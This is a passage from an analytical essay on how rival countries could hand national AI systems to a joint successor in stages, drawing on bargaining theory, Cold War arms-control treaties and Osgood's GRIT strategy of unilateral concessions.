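Agreeing on a final step makes the problem worse. Suppose each country has 9 units left and they agree to give them all up at once. Each would get 4.5 if both complied, but 13.5 by cheating while the other complied, so both cheat. Since both can see this coming, the step before becomes the real last step, and the same reasoning applies to it and to every earlier step, back to the first slice. With *C* = 0, no schedule with a fixed number of steps can be completed.

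If the relationship is worth 5, a twentieth of what each country's AI is worth to it, the exchange can finish in six steps.

| Step | Units held before | Largest safe slice | Units left (*C* = 5) | Units left if *C* = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 36.7 | 63.3 | 66.7 |
| 2 | 63.3 | 24.4 | 38.9 | 44.4 |
| 3 | 38.9 | 16.3 | 22.6 | 29.6 |
| 4 | 22.6 | 10.9 | 11.7 | 19.8 |
| 5 | 11.7 | 7.2 | 4.5 | 13.2 |
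| 6 | 4.5 | 4.8 (only 4.5 needed) | 0 | 8.8 |

The slices have to shrink because each country keeps its side of the exchange for the sake of the gains still to come, and those gains run out as the exchange goes on. At the last step no further gains remain and the slice is everything that is left, so *s* equals *R* and the condition reduces to *R* ≤ *C*. The final slice can therefore be no larger than the value of whatever lies outside the exchange. Handing over everything at once would need a relationship worth at least 100.

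A penalty works the same way as the relationship. If a side that cheated would certainly lose a deposit or face sanctions worth 5, *C* rises by 5. Either way, something outside the exchange has to deter cheating at the end.

The result also depends on how much each side values the other's disarmament. If a unit were worth 1.1 to the receiver instead of 1.5, the limit with *C* = 0 would fall from a third to an eleventh of what was left. Countries that fear each other only a little need many more steps, because they have less to lose by stopping.

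### Why start small?

The economist Thomas Schelling described the advantage of dividing a bargain in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He imagined two people who each agree to give a large sum to charity if the other does. Whoever pays first may be cheated. If they split the sum into many small payments and take turns, each can test the other's good faith without ever risking more than one payment.

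Economists later worked out when this succeeds. Rohan Pitchford and Christopher Snyder (2004) studied a seller who must invest before a buyer pays, with no enforceable contract. In their model, the seller makes a series of smaller and smaller investments, and the buyer pays for each one to avoid losing the next. The investments shrink for the same reason as the slices above. Tuomas Sandholm and Victor Lesser applied similar reasoning to software agents that trade without an enforcer, dividing each deal so that both agents gain more by finishing than by walking away.

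Anat Admati and Motty Perry (1991) studied a case closer to building a joint successor, in which two partners take turns paying for a project that is worth nothing until it is finished. Neither can recover what it has already spent. They found that the partners may abandon projects that would have been worth completing. The two sides could likewise spend money on a successor, abandon it half-built, and still be running their national systems.

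Laboratory experiments give another reason to start cautiously. James Andreoni and Larry Samuelson (2006) had people play a prisoner's dilemma twice. In this game each player does better by cheating, but both do better if both cooperate than if both cheat. The total at stake was fixed, but the share in the first round varied. Players did best when most of the stakes were in the second round. Roberto Weber (2006) tested groups whose members all gained if everyone worked hard but lost out if anyone held back. Large groups usually fail at this. Groups that began very small and grew slowly, with newcomers aware of the group's record, often did better.

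These results are compatible with the shrinking slices because they deal with a different danger. The calculation assumes that each country knows what the other wants. People in a laboratory don't know whether a stranger is willing to cooperate, and a small first round lets them find out while little is at stake. A slice can also be smaller than its limit, so A and B could begin with 10 units, then follow the largest safe slices and finish in seven steps instead of six. A sensible schedule might therefore start small, speed up, and slow down again near the end. However, students playing for modest sums are weak evidence about governments, and neither experiment let a player destroy the other's ability to continue.

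### Where the calculation breaks down

The example treats every unit as equally valuable, but the value of AI capability may instead depend on crossing a threshold. Suppose an AI that can cripple another country's networks needs at least 30 units to run. Cutting from 100 to 63 and then to 39 would reassure nobody. The whole value of the exchange would be in the one step that crosses 30, and the relationship would have to be worth 100 instead of 5 to make that step safe.

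Fearon and Powell found the same difficulty with land, where a mountain pass can't be handed over in halves and whoever holds it gains a sudden advantage. Powell shows that the jump in advantage has to be fairly large to cause a war on its own, at least *d*/(1 − *d*), or 25 percentage points if war would destroy a fifth of the prize. A small threshold might therefore do little harm. If nobody knew exactly where the threshold was, the risk would be spread across the steps, which could make the process smoother, though one side might still discover afterwards that it had crossed the threshold first. There may be another threshold when a side has given up almost everything, because a small hidden remnant could be enough to rebuild from.

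*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an online essay, applies Fearon's argument to an extreme case. It claims that commitment problems contribute to a significant risk of pre-emptive war as one state approaches artificial superintelligence. If such a system would give its owner lasting control over everyone else, a state that cheated at the last stage of the handover could take what it wanted without the other side's consent, so the prospect of losing future cooperation would not deter it.

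Even without such an extreme advantage, *C* counts only if the victim would end the relationship. A country that has just lost its AI might need its rival's trade more than ever and decide to overlook the betrayal. A rival that expected this would have little reason to stay honest.

The example also starts with equal holdings, but one side usually leads. Suppose A has 100 units and B has 60. If both disarm completely, A loses 100 and gains 90, so it ends up 10 worse off even if B is honest. B loses 60 and gains 150. With these payoffs, a leader benefits only if its rival holds more than two-thirds as much as it does. In 1946 the Soviet Union had no bombs to give up. It could offer only a promise not to build any, which helps explain why the Americans wanted inspectors first.

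B could compensate A, perhaps with trade concessions or a greater share of the successor's computing time, since its gain of 90 is much larger than A's loss. But the compensation has to come in stages too. If B provides it all at the start, A can take it and keep its AI, and if B promises it for the end, A will no longer have its AI as leverage to make B deliver. The two sides might also disagree about who is ahead and by how much, and the lead could change while they negotiate.

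## How do arms treaties keep reductions balanced at every stage?

In the summer of 1961, John McCloy, President Kennedy's disarmament adviser, and Valerian Zorin, a Soviet deputy foreign minister, met in Washington, Moscow and New York to try to settle in principle what Baruch and Gromyko had argued over in 1946. Their governments reported the outcome that September in the United Nations' *Joint Statement of Agreed Principles for Disarmament Negotiations* (1961).

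Two of its eight principles deal with the order of steps. States should disarm in stages with time limits, and each new stage should begin only after a review finds that all states have completed the previous one, inspectors have verified this, and any further inspections needed are ready to start. The measures should also be balanced so that no state or group of states could gain a military advantage at any stage.

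The statement did not define what counted as an advantage. U.S. Secretary of State Dean Rusk said by telephone that it was "not a disarmament agreement or plan", according to the U.S. Department of State's *Telegram From the Mission to the United Nations*.

The McCloy-Zorin Accords also left out a sentence McCloy wanted, which would have had inspectors check the weapons each side kept as well as those it destroyed. Watching a country destroy 100 missiles doesn't show how many it has left, but Zorin refused to include the sentence. The same dispute could arise in a handover, because inspectors who watch a country send 10,000 chips to the joint successor don't learn how many it still has.

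### What to cut first

Both governments published full disarmament plans the following spring that repeated the rule against military advantage almost word for word, but the governments still disagreed about what to cut first.

The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Blueprint for the Peace Race* (1962) proposed cutting every major category of weapon by 30% over three years, halving what remained over the next three, and then eliminating the rest. A country with 100 missiles and 1,000 tanks would have had 70 missiles and 700 tanks after the first stage, and 35 missiles and 350 tanks after the second.

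The Soviet draft would have eliminated every means of delivering nuclear weapons in the first stage: missiles, bombers, submarines, and any warships and artillery able to carry out a nuclear attack. It would also have closed all foreign military bases at the same time.

The United States relied on its bombers, missiles and overseas bases to offset the large Soviet army in Europe, so the Soviet order of reductions would have removed the main American strengths first. The American order would have kept the proportions between the two arsenals, including the American lead in long-range weapons. Each government could sincerely call its own order balanced. When the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee (ENDC) discussed the plans in Geneva, the Indian delegate acknowledged a strong difference of opinion on missiles and bases and left the matter to the American and Soviet co-chairmen.

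Moscow later moved closer to the American position. In September 1962 it accepted a 30% first cut in conventional weapons and offered to let both countries keep a few intercontinental missiles until the end of the second stage. In 1965 it extended that offer to the end of the third stage, but neither plan became a treaty.

A similar argument could arise over AI. If the United States has more advanced chips and China has more electricity and factories, American negotiators might propose that every country give up the same share of each resource, while Chinese negotiators might want the largest training clusters given up first. Each proposal could satisfy the 1961 principle under its own side's definition of an advantage.

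### Four schedules that took effect

Four later treaties set out reductions in enough detail to compare. The Chemical Weapons Convention's reduction schedule is in its *Annex on Implementation and Verification*. The *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (1987) abolished American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The U.S. Department of State's *START Treaty* contains the text of the first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I), which limited the two countries' long-range nuclear weapons. The *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE)* covered tanks, artillery, aircraft and other non-nuclear arms held by NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact.

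| Treaty | Steps | What kept the stages balanced | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention, in force April 1997 | Each state destroys 1% of its most dangerous chemical weapons by April 2000, 20% by 2002, 45% by 2004 and 100% by 2007, or 2012 with an extension | Equal percentages | Russia finished in September 2017 and the United States in July 2023 |
| INF Treaty, in force June 1988 | No shorter-range missiles by December 1989; intermediate-range missiles with at most 200 warheads per country by November 1990, and none by June 1991 | Equal ceilings, with inspections first | Both countries finished on time, destroying 846 American and 1,846 Soviet missiles |
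| START I, in force December 1994 | At most 2,100 missiles and bombers and 9,150 warheads per country by December 1997; 1,900 and 7,950 by 1999; 1,600 and 6,000 by 2001 | Equal ceilings, with lower limits on some weapons | Both countries met the final limits on time |
| CFE Treaty, applied from July 1992 | Each state completes 25% of its required cuts by November 1993, 60% by 1994 and 100% by 1995 | Equal ceilings for the two alliances, reached by equal percentages of each state's cuts | States had made over 70% of the cuts by the second deadline, but Russia later needed new terms for some regions |

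### Equal percentages and equal ceilings

The chemical weapons schedule is the simplest because every country destroys the same share of its own stock by the same date. Russia declared about 40,000 tonnes and the United States about 28,000. If both had been exactly at the 45% mark, Russia would have had 22,000 tonnes left and the United States 15,400. The gap would have shrunk from 12,000 tonnes to 6,600, but Russia would still have had about 1.4 times as much as the United States.

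The steps grow over time, from 1% in the first three years to 55% in the last three. In the previous section the steps shrank, because each side's incentive to cheat limited the size of the last one. The annex gives practical reasons for its order, including building confidence early and gaining experience of the work. The large last step was tolerable partly because the United States and Russia both kept nuclear weapons, so a country that hid some nerve gas at the end would have gained little over its rival.

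The INF Treaty set the same warhead ceiling for the United States and the Soviet Union, although their arsenals were very different. The Soviet SS-20 missile carried three warheads and each American missile carried one, so a limit of 200 warheads allowed 66 SS-20s or 200 American missiles. A limit of 200 missiles would have let the Soviet Union keep three times as many warheads as the United States. Both countries eventually had to eliminate these missiles, so the Soviet Union, which had more, destroyed over twice as many as the United States.

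START I used falling ceilings too. They cut long-range American warheads by about 15% and Soviet ones by 25%, according to Atomic Archive's summary, *Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (1991)*. Inspectors could not easily know how many cruise missiles each bomber would carry in a war, so the treaty assigned each one a fixed number of warheads. It counted ten for each of the first 150 American bombers that could launch long-range nuclear cruise missiles and eight for each of the first 180 Soviet ones, for totals of 1,500 and 1,440. A bomber with other nuclear weapons counted as a single warhead. The official totals therefore understated the real arsenals, but each country could check them.

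The CFE Treaty had the most uneven start. NATO governments believed the Warsaw Pact had the stronger conventional forces, though an encyclopedia entry, *CFE Treaty*, notes that this belief may have been exaggerated. Earlier talks on mutual cuts ran from 1973 to 1987 without result. The entry credits the breakthrough mainly to Mikhail Gorbachev's change of Soviet foreign policy.

The treaty gave each alliance the same ceiling in each of five categories, which the OSCE text lists as battle tanks, armoured combat vehicles, artillery, combat aircraft and combat helicopters. The further a country was above its own limit, the more it had to cut. Each had to make a quarter of its cuts by the first deadline, so a country that had to scrap 4,000 tanks had to scrap 1,000, and one that had to scrap 400 had to scrap 100. The ceilings applied only from month 40, according to *Article VI*, an American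 analysis of the treaty.

According to a second encyclopedia entry, *Conventional Forces in Europe Treaty*, all the parties met the later reduction targets, but Russia had difficulty with separate limits on forces near its northern and southern borders and kept negotiating changes because of unrest in Chechnya.

### The most threatening weapons

A country could meet an overall limit by scrapping its least useful weapons and keeping the ones its rival feared most. START I prevented this by setting lower limits on particular weapons within its overall limits. Each country could have at most 154 heavy intercontinental missiles, which was half the number the Soviet Union had. The United States had none. The number of warheads on ballistic missiles also had to fall faster than the total, because a ballistic missile can cross the world in about half an hour, whereas a bomber takes hours and its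 crew can turn back.

Until the final elimination under the INF Treaty, neither the United States nor the Soviet Union could let ballistic missiles make up a larger share of its intermediate-range force than in November 1987. This stopped either country from scrapping its slower cruise missiles first and saving the ballistic ones for last. Both countries also had to move their deployed shorter-range missiles to elimination sites within 90 days of the treaty taking effect, more than a year before the deadline for destroying them.

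The Chemical Weapons Convention gave states ten years to destroy the most dangerous category of weapons but only five for the other two, which covered less dangerous chemicals, empty shells and equipment. This is probably because destroying nerve agents safely requires specialised plants, which take time to build.

For AI, the obvious candidates for early removal are large groups of closely linked chips that can train new models. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes one way to make these chips less threatening without removing them. Engineers would connect them in groups of, for example, 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow links to everything else. Each group could still run a model that produces text, but it could not efficiently join others in training a new one.

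A sub-limit on training clusters would let a country give up most of its training capacity while its hospitals kept running. But it would do little to reassure a rival who fears cyberattacks by existing models, since such attacks need only the chips that run those models. If the two countries fear different things, the sub-limit is unlikely to be enough.

The links between chips should also be hard to restore. START I let the United States count fewer warheads on its Minuteman III missiles if it removed the extras, but it also had to destroy the platform that held them and install a new one. Otherwise it could have put the warheads back. A software setting that slows the links could likewise be changed back.

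### Inspection before cuts

The INF Treaty required each country to give the other updated figures on its missiles, launchers and bases within 30 days of the treaty's entry into force. Between day 30 and day 90, inspectors visited the listed bases and support sites, except the factories, to check the figures. Destruction could begin during this time, but the first ceiling on intermediate-range missiles did not apply until more than two years later. Inspections continued for ten years after the deadline for eliminating the last missiles.

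This order disadvantages a country that values secrecy. The American plan of 1962 tried to reduce that disadvantage by linking the amount of inspection to the amount of disarmament. A country would divide its territory into zones and declare how many weapons each contained, but not where. It would reveal the exact locations in a zone only after other countries chose that zone for inspection. Inspectors would have covered the whole country by the end of the third stage.

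The same method could work for chips. If country A declares 200,000 chips in one region and country B chooses that region for inspection, A must show where all 200,000 are. A takes a large risk if it lies about any region, but B doesn't receive a map of all of A's data centres on the first day. Scher and Thiergart think states could begin physical inspections immediately if they allowed access, with inspectors counting chips and installing cameras to make sure none leave.

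An initial count is especially useful because later cuts are calculated as percentages of it. A country that hides 100,000 chips before the first count can keep them through every later step while its reported cuts appear to comply fully.

### A date or a proof

The 1961 principles called for proof that each stage was complete before the next began. The four treaties mostly set dates instead, and a country that missed one was still bound by the next. Under the chemical weapons convention, a country given extra time to destroy 20% of its stockpile still had to destroy 45% on schedule.

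Finke describes a similar choice for relaxing a cap on AI training. A fixed date is easy to check but doesn't show whether the danger has passed. A condition based on a direct measure of safety would be more useful, but the parties might disagree about whether it had been met. In a handover, a country could use such a disagreement to keep its national system longer.

Countries can miss fixed deadlines, as happened under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Its annex allowed extensions of up to five years, but the two largest holders, the United States and Russia, missed the extended deadline too. When it passed in April 2012, the United States had destroyed about 90% of its stock and Russia about 60%. Russia finished more than five years after that date, and the United States eleven years after it.

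Much of the delay had practical causes. Russia was short of money, and many Americans living near the storage sites objected to burning the chemicals there. The United States helped pay for a Russian destruction plant. Other members let the work continue with extra reporting, and the convention survived.

Countries would find it harder to be this patient in a handover, because a national AI system could keep improving during a delay. If B was six years behind in destroying its nerve gas, A didn't have to worry that the gas was getting better every month. A country would also find it harder to blame a delay on practical problems, since deleting a model takes minutes. A better rule might set dates for the early steps, which a country can reverse, and require proof before any country deletes its weights.

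### Ukraine's warheads

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, it left about 1,900 long-range nuclear warheads in Ukraine, although Moscow kept control of the launch codes. In January 1994 the American, Russian and Ukrainian presidents signed the Trilateral Statement, which set out how the warheads would go to Russia for dismantling.

The three countries matched the warhead transfers with compensation. Over the first ten months, Ukraine was to send at least 200 warheads to Russia and remove the warheads from all its SS-24s, the most modern missiles on its territory. In return, Russia was to send 100 tonnes of fuel for Ukrainian nuclear power stations, and the United States advanced Russia $60 million to help cover the cost. The last warheads left Ukraine in June 1996.

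This was an exchange in slices, but unlike in the previous section's example, the two sides traded different kinds of goods. Ukraine gave up warheads, which made Russia feel safer, and received fuel to generate electricity. If Russia had stopped sending fuel, Ukraine could have stopped sending warheads.

The security promises were separate from this exchange. Ukraine joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in December 1994, which allowed START I to take effect. On the same day, the United States, Britain and Russia promised in the Budapest Memorandum to respect Ukraine's independence and borders and not to use force against it. The memorandum had no means of enforcement. Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

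The fuel arrived while Ukraine still had warheads to trade, but the promises mattered most once it had none left to withhold. In the preamble of their 2010 arms treaty, the *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*, Washington and Moscow thanked Ukraine for its contribution to nuclear disarmament.

Ukraine's case is weaker evidence about AI than it first appears. Ukraine could not readily fire the missiles, and trying to take control of them might have brought on a crisis in the 1990s. It is hard to know whether keeping them would have prevented the later wars. Still, a country in a handover should arrange to receive anything essential before it takes its last step. This works for a share of the successor's computing time, which can arrive in batches, but not for a promise of protection.

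### What to count

All four treaties depend on things that inspectors can count. The equivalent for AI could be chips, training runs, tasks or model capability.

Chips are the easiest to count, but they differ in power, so a country could retire old ones, buy fewer but better ones, and end up with more compute. The American plan of 1962 addressed this problem for large aircraft and longer-range missiles by requiring the same percentage cut in destructive capability as in numbers, so a country that built a more powerful weapon had to destroy enough old ones to make up for it. Negotiators could convert every chip into a common unit based on its maximum speed, just as START I assigned a fixed number of warheads to a bomber.

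A country can stop doing training runs, but it can't hand over half of those it has already done. A limit on their size can prevent new models, so it might suit an early stage. Scher and Thiergart regard the size of a run as only a proxy for danger. They also warn that a country might split a forbidden run among many small data centres, so inspectors might have to monitor sites with only a few thousand chips.

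Measuring the handover by tasks is closer to its purpose. The parties could agree that the successor will defend 10% of hospital networks this year and 30% next year. People can see whether this is happening, but tasks differ in importance, and a country could transfer its hospital defences while keeping its cyberweapons. A country could also easily take tasks back while its old model still exists.

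Governments fear model capability itself, which is also the hardest thing to count. Scher and Thiergart note that the science of testing models is still at an early stage. Even if a test could confirm that a model was safe or weak, inspectors would still need to know that it was the model the country really used. Capability is also hard to reduce in measured steps, because a country can delete its most capable model but can't hand over half of that model's capability for destruction.

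A workable schedule would probably measure its regular steps in chips and limit large training clusters. The successor's performance on tasks would show whether it was ready to take on more. Deleting weights would be a separate event with its own conditions, because no reduction in chips can show that every copy is gone.

### Two unequal chip stocks

Suppose country A has 1,000,000 chips and country B has 400,000, all equally fast. They plan to transfer all of them to the joint successor in four steps. They could each give up 25% of their original stock at each step, or agree on a common ceiling that falls by 250,000 chips at each step.

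| After | A, equal percentages | B, equal percentages | A, common ceiling | B, common ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1,000,000 | 400,000 | 1,000,000 | 400,000 |
| Step 1 | 750,000 | 300,000 | 750,000 | 400,000 |
| Step 2 | 500,000 | 200,000 | 500,000 | 400,000 |
| Step 3 | 250,000 | 100,000 | 250,000 | 250,000 |
| Step 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If both countries cut by equal percentages, A has two and a half times as many chips as B until both reach zero. If the number of chips determines how many copies of a model each country can run, A keeps its whole relative lead, so a leader will usually propose equal percentages and describe them as fair.

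Equal percentage cuts can even make B's position worse. Suppose a country needs 320,000 chips to train a model that could break through the other's defences. Both countries can do this at the start. B loses the ability at the first step and A at the third, so for two stages only A has it, even though both have cut by the same percentage. This clearly breaks the 1961 rule.

A common ceiling avoids the problem. A ceiling that forces B below 320,000 chips also forces A below 320,000, so both lose the ability to train the dangerous model at the same step. This holds whatever the threshold, which is useful because nobody may know it exactly. The CFE method doesn't have this advantage. Suppose each country had to get down to 200,000 chips and had made 60% of its cuts. A would have 520,000 and B 280,000, so again only A could train the dangerous model.

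Under the ceiling, A gives up half its chips before B gives up any, so A would reasonably ask for something in return. B could open its data centres to inspectors during those first two steps. The Soviet Union accepted unequal cuts under the INF Treaty, but Gorbachev wanted better relations with the West, and both the Soviet Union and the United States kept thousands of long-range nuclear weapons.

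A might need more than inspections. As in the previous section's unequal example, A would lose by disarming completely even if B did the same, so B would have to compensate it in stages. With those payoffs and 10,000 chips to a unit, A ends up 40 worse off and B 110 better off, so the compensation would have to be worth between 40 and 110. B could provide it the way Ukraine received its fuel, with one batch for each of A's cuts.

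### What the treaties leave out

The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed the missiles covered by the INF Treaty without replacing them, and relied on other weapons. An AI system that guards a hospital network can't be retired without a replacement, because the network still needs protection.

The American plan of 1962 came closest to a handover. As countries disarmed, the United Nations would have built up a peace force, starting in the second stage, until the force could keep the peace in a disarmed world. The 1961 statement included the same general idea. But neither the American nor the Soviet plan took effect, so no government learned how to balance a shared body's growing strength against its members' declining strength.

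For a handover, the treaties' schedules would also need to list what the successor can do at each step. If country A transfers its chips before the successor can protect A's hospitals, A is exposed. If A waits until the successor has been shown to work, country B may see A as keeping its old system while gaining a new one.

The successor would also create an imbalance that missile treaties didn't have to address. If A relies on it for hospitals, power and defence while B still uses it only for traffic lights, an interruption would hurt A much more, even if both countries had transferred the same share of their chips.

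## Can one side safely make the first move?

Arms treaties balance cuts that two governments have already agreed to make, but Washington and Beijing have no such agreement on AI. Charles Osgood, a psychologist at the University of Illinois, argued in *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962) that one side could start without an agreement. In his strategy, graduated reciprocation in tension reduction (GRIT), one country makes a series of small, announced concessions and invites its rival to reply in kind.

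Osgood pointed out that the United States and the Soviet Union already copied each other without any treaty, because each new weapon on one side prompted the other side to build one too. In October 1961 he told Tocsin, a Harvard disarmament group, that this pattern gave grounds for hope, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit of 'Unilateral Initiatives'* (1961). He wanted arms reductions by one side to prompt reductions by the other in the same way.

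### Osgood's rules

The Clinton St. Quarterly (1987), an American magazine, quotes six of the rules from Osgood's book. Others protect the country that goes first.

A country using GRIT first announces what it will do and explains that the step is part of a deliberate policy of reducing tension. Without the explanation, its rival might mistake the concession for weakness or a trick. Until the announcement, the country should keep the rival from predicting what the concession will be, or where and when it will come, so that the rival can't prepare to exploit it.

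The country then carries out the step on schedule, whether or not the rival has reacted. Osgood wanted each step to be as unambiguous and easy to check as possible.

No step may remove the country's ability to retaliate. In Osgood's 1962 version, this meant keeping enough nuclear weapons to deter a nuclear attack and enough other forces to meet a smaller attack. In *Just GRIT and Bear It* (2021), the arms control researcher Sarah Bidgood notes that his 1980 version has ten conditions and puts much more emphasis on protection against betrayal.

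Each announcement invites a reply but doesn't demand one. In his 1960s essay *Unilateral Initiatives*, the sociologist Irving Louis Horowitz argued that a concession is genuine only if the country making it doesn't demand a matching one before or after. A country that demands a particular reply is back in a negotiation, and its rival can refuse for the usual reasons.

The country must also keep making concessions for a considerable time without a reply, even if trouble breaks out elsewhere, because a government that has been hostile for years will probably suspect the first few. The concessions should vary across science, trade, law and weapons, partly so that a long unanswered series doesn't leave the country dangerously weak in one area.

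The country decides how much risk to take next based on the size of the rival's response. If the rival tries to exploit a concession, the country resists firmly on that point and continues the policy elsewhere.

Suppose country A has 1,000,000 chips. In March it announces that it will switch off 10,000 in April, 10,000 in June and 10,000 in August, and it invites country B's engineers to watch. B does nothing in April or June, and A goes ahead in August anyway. A has then given up 3% of its compute, and could switch those chips back on the same day. If B then switches off 1% of its own chips, A might switch off 20,000 next. If B sends spies into the data centre with the engineers, A expels them and makes its next concession in another field.

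### How GRIT differs from tit-for-tat and from negotiation

A player using tit-for-tat cooperates on the first move and then copies the other player's last move. The strategy won the computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980. It works well between players who start on good terms, but two hostile players who both use it will copy each other's hostility indefinitely. GRIT can break this pattern because one side makes several friendly moves before the other has earned them.

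In a negotiation, the two sides settle the terms before anyone acts, so each can hold out for better ones. Under GRIT, one country acts first, and the terms emerge from what the two sides do. Osgood called it "more like courtship than marriage". He did not see it as a replacement for treaties, but thought it might give stalled talks momentum.

GRIT also differs from unilateral disarmament, though critics often confused the two. Horowitz describes unilateral disarmament as a country rapidly dismantling at least its entire nuclear force, whatever its opponent does. Under GRIT, a country that receives no reply for a long time has given up only a few small things.

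### How likely must a reply be?

Moving first is risky, and the size of the move determines how likely the other side must be to reciprocate for the risk to be worth taking. In the earlier exchange example, a country loses 1 for each unit of AI capability it gives up, and each country gains 50 if both give up all 100 of their units.

Suppose A gives up *x* units before B has promised anything. With probability *p*, B responds and the full exchange follows. Otherwise A loses *x* and stops. The move is worthwhile if 50*p* is greater than *x*(1 − *p*), which gives:

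*p* > *x* / (50 + *x*)

A one-unit move is worth making if it has at least a 2% chance of success. The minimum is 17% for a ten-unit move and 44% for a forty-unit move. A government could therefore reasonably make a very small concession even if it thinks its rival will almost certainly ignore it.

These odds apply only if the exchange runs to the end once it starts. If A expects it to collapse after each side has given up ten units, A's gain is 5 instead of 50, and even a one-unit opening needs a 17% chance of being answered. A also loses as much from ten unanswered one-unit moves as from a single ten-unit move, though it can stop partway through the smaller moves.

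A very small concession may also fail to persuade anyone. In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000), the political scientist Andrew Kydd argued that a gesture reassures a rival only if a state that planned to cheat would be unwilling to make it. Almost any government would switch off 1% of its chips to lull its rival. The best first concession is therefore small enough that the side making it can survive if it fails, but large enough that a cheat would be unwilling to make it. Persisting with concessions, as Osgood insisted, helps because a cheat has less reason to keep up a bluff that isn't working.

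### What happened in the laboratory

Psychologists tested GRIT mostly with versions of the prisoner's dilemma, the game that Andreoni and Samuelson used. In most of these experiments, volunteers played against an opponent whose moves followed a script.

Marc Pilisuk and Paul Skolnick published one of the first tests, *Inducing Trust*, in 1968. Their players could convert missiles into factories. One scripted opponent copied the player's previous move, while another disarmed slightly further than the player had. Players cooperated more with either scripted opponent than real players did with each other, but the conciliatory opponent did not clearly draw more cooperation than the one that copied.

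Later experiments were more favourable. In *Inducing Cooperation by Groups and Individuals* (Lindskold and Collins, 1978), 32 groups and 32 individuals played 30 rounds against one of four scripts. The GRIT script included a general statement of intent, announcements of specific choices, and some retaliation if the player exploited it. The other scripts were a competitive one with deceitful announcements, a silent tit-for-tat, and one that cooperated half the time.

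GRIT produced more cooperation than the other three scripts, among both groups and individuals. In the last ten rounds, all four scripts called for cooperation every time with no announcements, and GRIT's advantage disappeared towards the end. It may be that GRIT gets people to cooperate sooner, and that steady cooperation eventually has the same effect without announcements.

A second experiment examined the danger of going first. In *Conciliation with Simultaneous or Sequential Interaction*, Lindskold (1979) had 96 people choose before, after or at the same time as a scripted opponent. Those who chose after the opponent could see that it had cooperated and take advantage. In the middle ten rounds, the opponent either followed GRIT or cooperated half the time. GRIT led to more cooperation in all three orders, even when the opponent chose first and was most exposed. The difference lasted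 through the final ten rounds, although the opponent had stopped retaliating, so the two experiments differ on how long the effect lasts.

Lindskold's 1978 review in *Psychological Bulletin* found support for most of Osgood's recommendations. Patchen (1987), in *Strategies for Eliciting Cooperation from an Adversary*, compared laboratory studies with studies of real governments. Both kinds supported a general policy of reciprocating, combined with unilateral gestures to break a deadlock. This is closer to tit-for-tat with occasional generosity than to the full GRIT programme.

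The experiments are weak evidence of how governments behave when the stakes are high. A volunteer who trusts the wrong opponent loses a few points and plays the next round, while a government might lose a war. Volunteers also finish thirty rounds in under an hour, but a government may have to defend an unanswered concession to voters for a year.

The result for groups helps a little, since a group has to agree on its choices, but a small group of volunteers has no weapons factories or elections. Horowitz doubted that factory workers who depended on military contracts would welcome disarmament. He also thought that officials under stress behave irrationally, particularly when acting rationally brings them so little reward.

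### Kennedy's pause in 1963

On 10 June 1963, in a speech at American University, President Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries held back too. Five days later the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, ordered a halt to the production of strategic bombers, according to the Clinton St. Quarterly. Within ten days of the speech, the two countries agreed to install a hotline. In August they and Britain signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground.

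The sociologist Amitai Etzioni, who studied these events in *The Kennedy Experiment* (1967), thought the initiatives succeeded so well that they alarmed the American government. The Soviet Union began to offer initiatives of its own, and Washington had to answer them or spoil the new mood. West Germany objected more and more bitterly, and an election year was coming. By the autumn the exchange had stalled.

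If Etzioni is right, a government that starts GRIT should decide beforehand how far it will go, because its rival may ask for more than expected.

Kennedy was probably not following Osgood's plan. McGeorge Bundy, his national security adviser, said many years later that he had only recently heard of GRIT and that Kennedy had no initiatives in mind beyond the speech. Kennedy's papers include a copy of Osgood's book, but Bidgood notes that a man in Ann Arbor, Michigan, sent it.

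A more serious doubt is whether the speech caused the Soviet response. Khrushchev had agreed to hold test-ban talks in Moscow before Kennedy spoke, and Kennedy announced the talks in the same speech. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had frightened both governments. Both had completed large series of atmospheric tests in 1962, so neither gave up much by pausing. Missiles were already making bombers less important, and Khrushchev's quarrel with China gave him a reason to improve relations with the West.

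Kennedy's move may therefore have sped up a reply from a rival who was already willing. The two countries also kept testing underground, which made the concession easier for both.

### Gorbachev's moratorium

Mikhail Gorbachev made a similar offer, but the United States was less willing to reciprocate. The Soviet Union stopped all nuclear tests on 6 August 1985 and invited the United States to do the same. Gorbachev extended the moratorium several times while the United States carried out more than 20 tests. The Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987.

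American officials said the Soviet Union had just finished a busy round of tests and could pause without losing much. They also doubted they could detect every violation, and they wanted to keep testing to develop new warheads and check old ones. The Reagan administration instead invited Soviet experts to measure the size of an explosion in Nevada.

In 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, a private American environmental group, arranged with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to place seismometers near the main Soviet nuclear test site. The arrangement weakened the argument that the Soviet Union would never accept monitoring on its own territory.

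Gorbachev's moratorium on nuclear testing met most of Osgood's conditions. He announced it, invited the United States to reply, and continued for a year and a half without a reply, while the Soviet arsenal remained intact. But it asked the United States to give up its own tests, which the Reagan administration valued more than a Soviet pause. A concession is unlikely to draw a matching one from a rival that wants to continue the activity being paused.

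Gorbachev's defenders can point out that the INF Treaty followed in December 1987, after he had made several other concessions. Others credit the American arms build-up or Soviet economic weakness. One case can't show which explanation is right, but it shows that an unanswered initiative can do little harm, since the Soviet Union lost some test data and then resumed testing.

### The cuts of 1991

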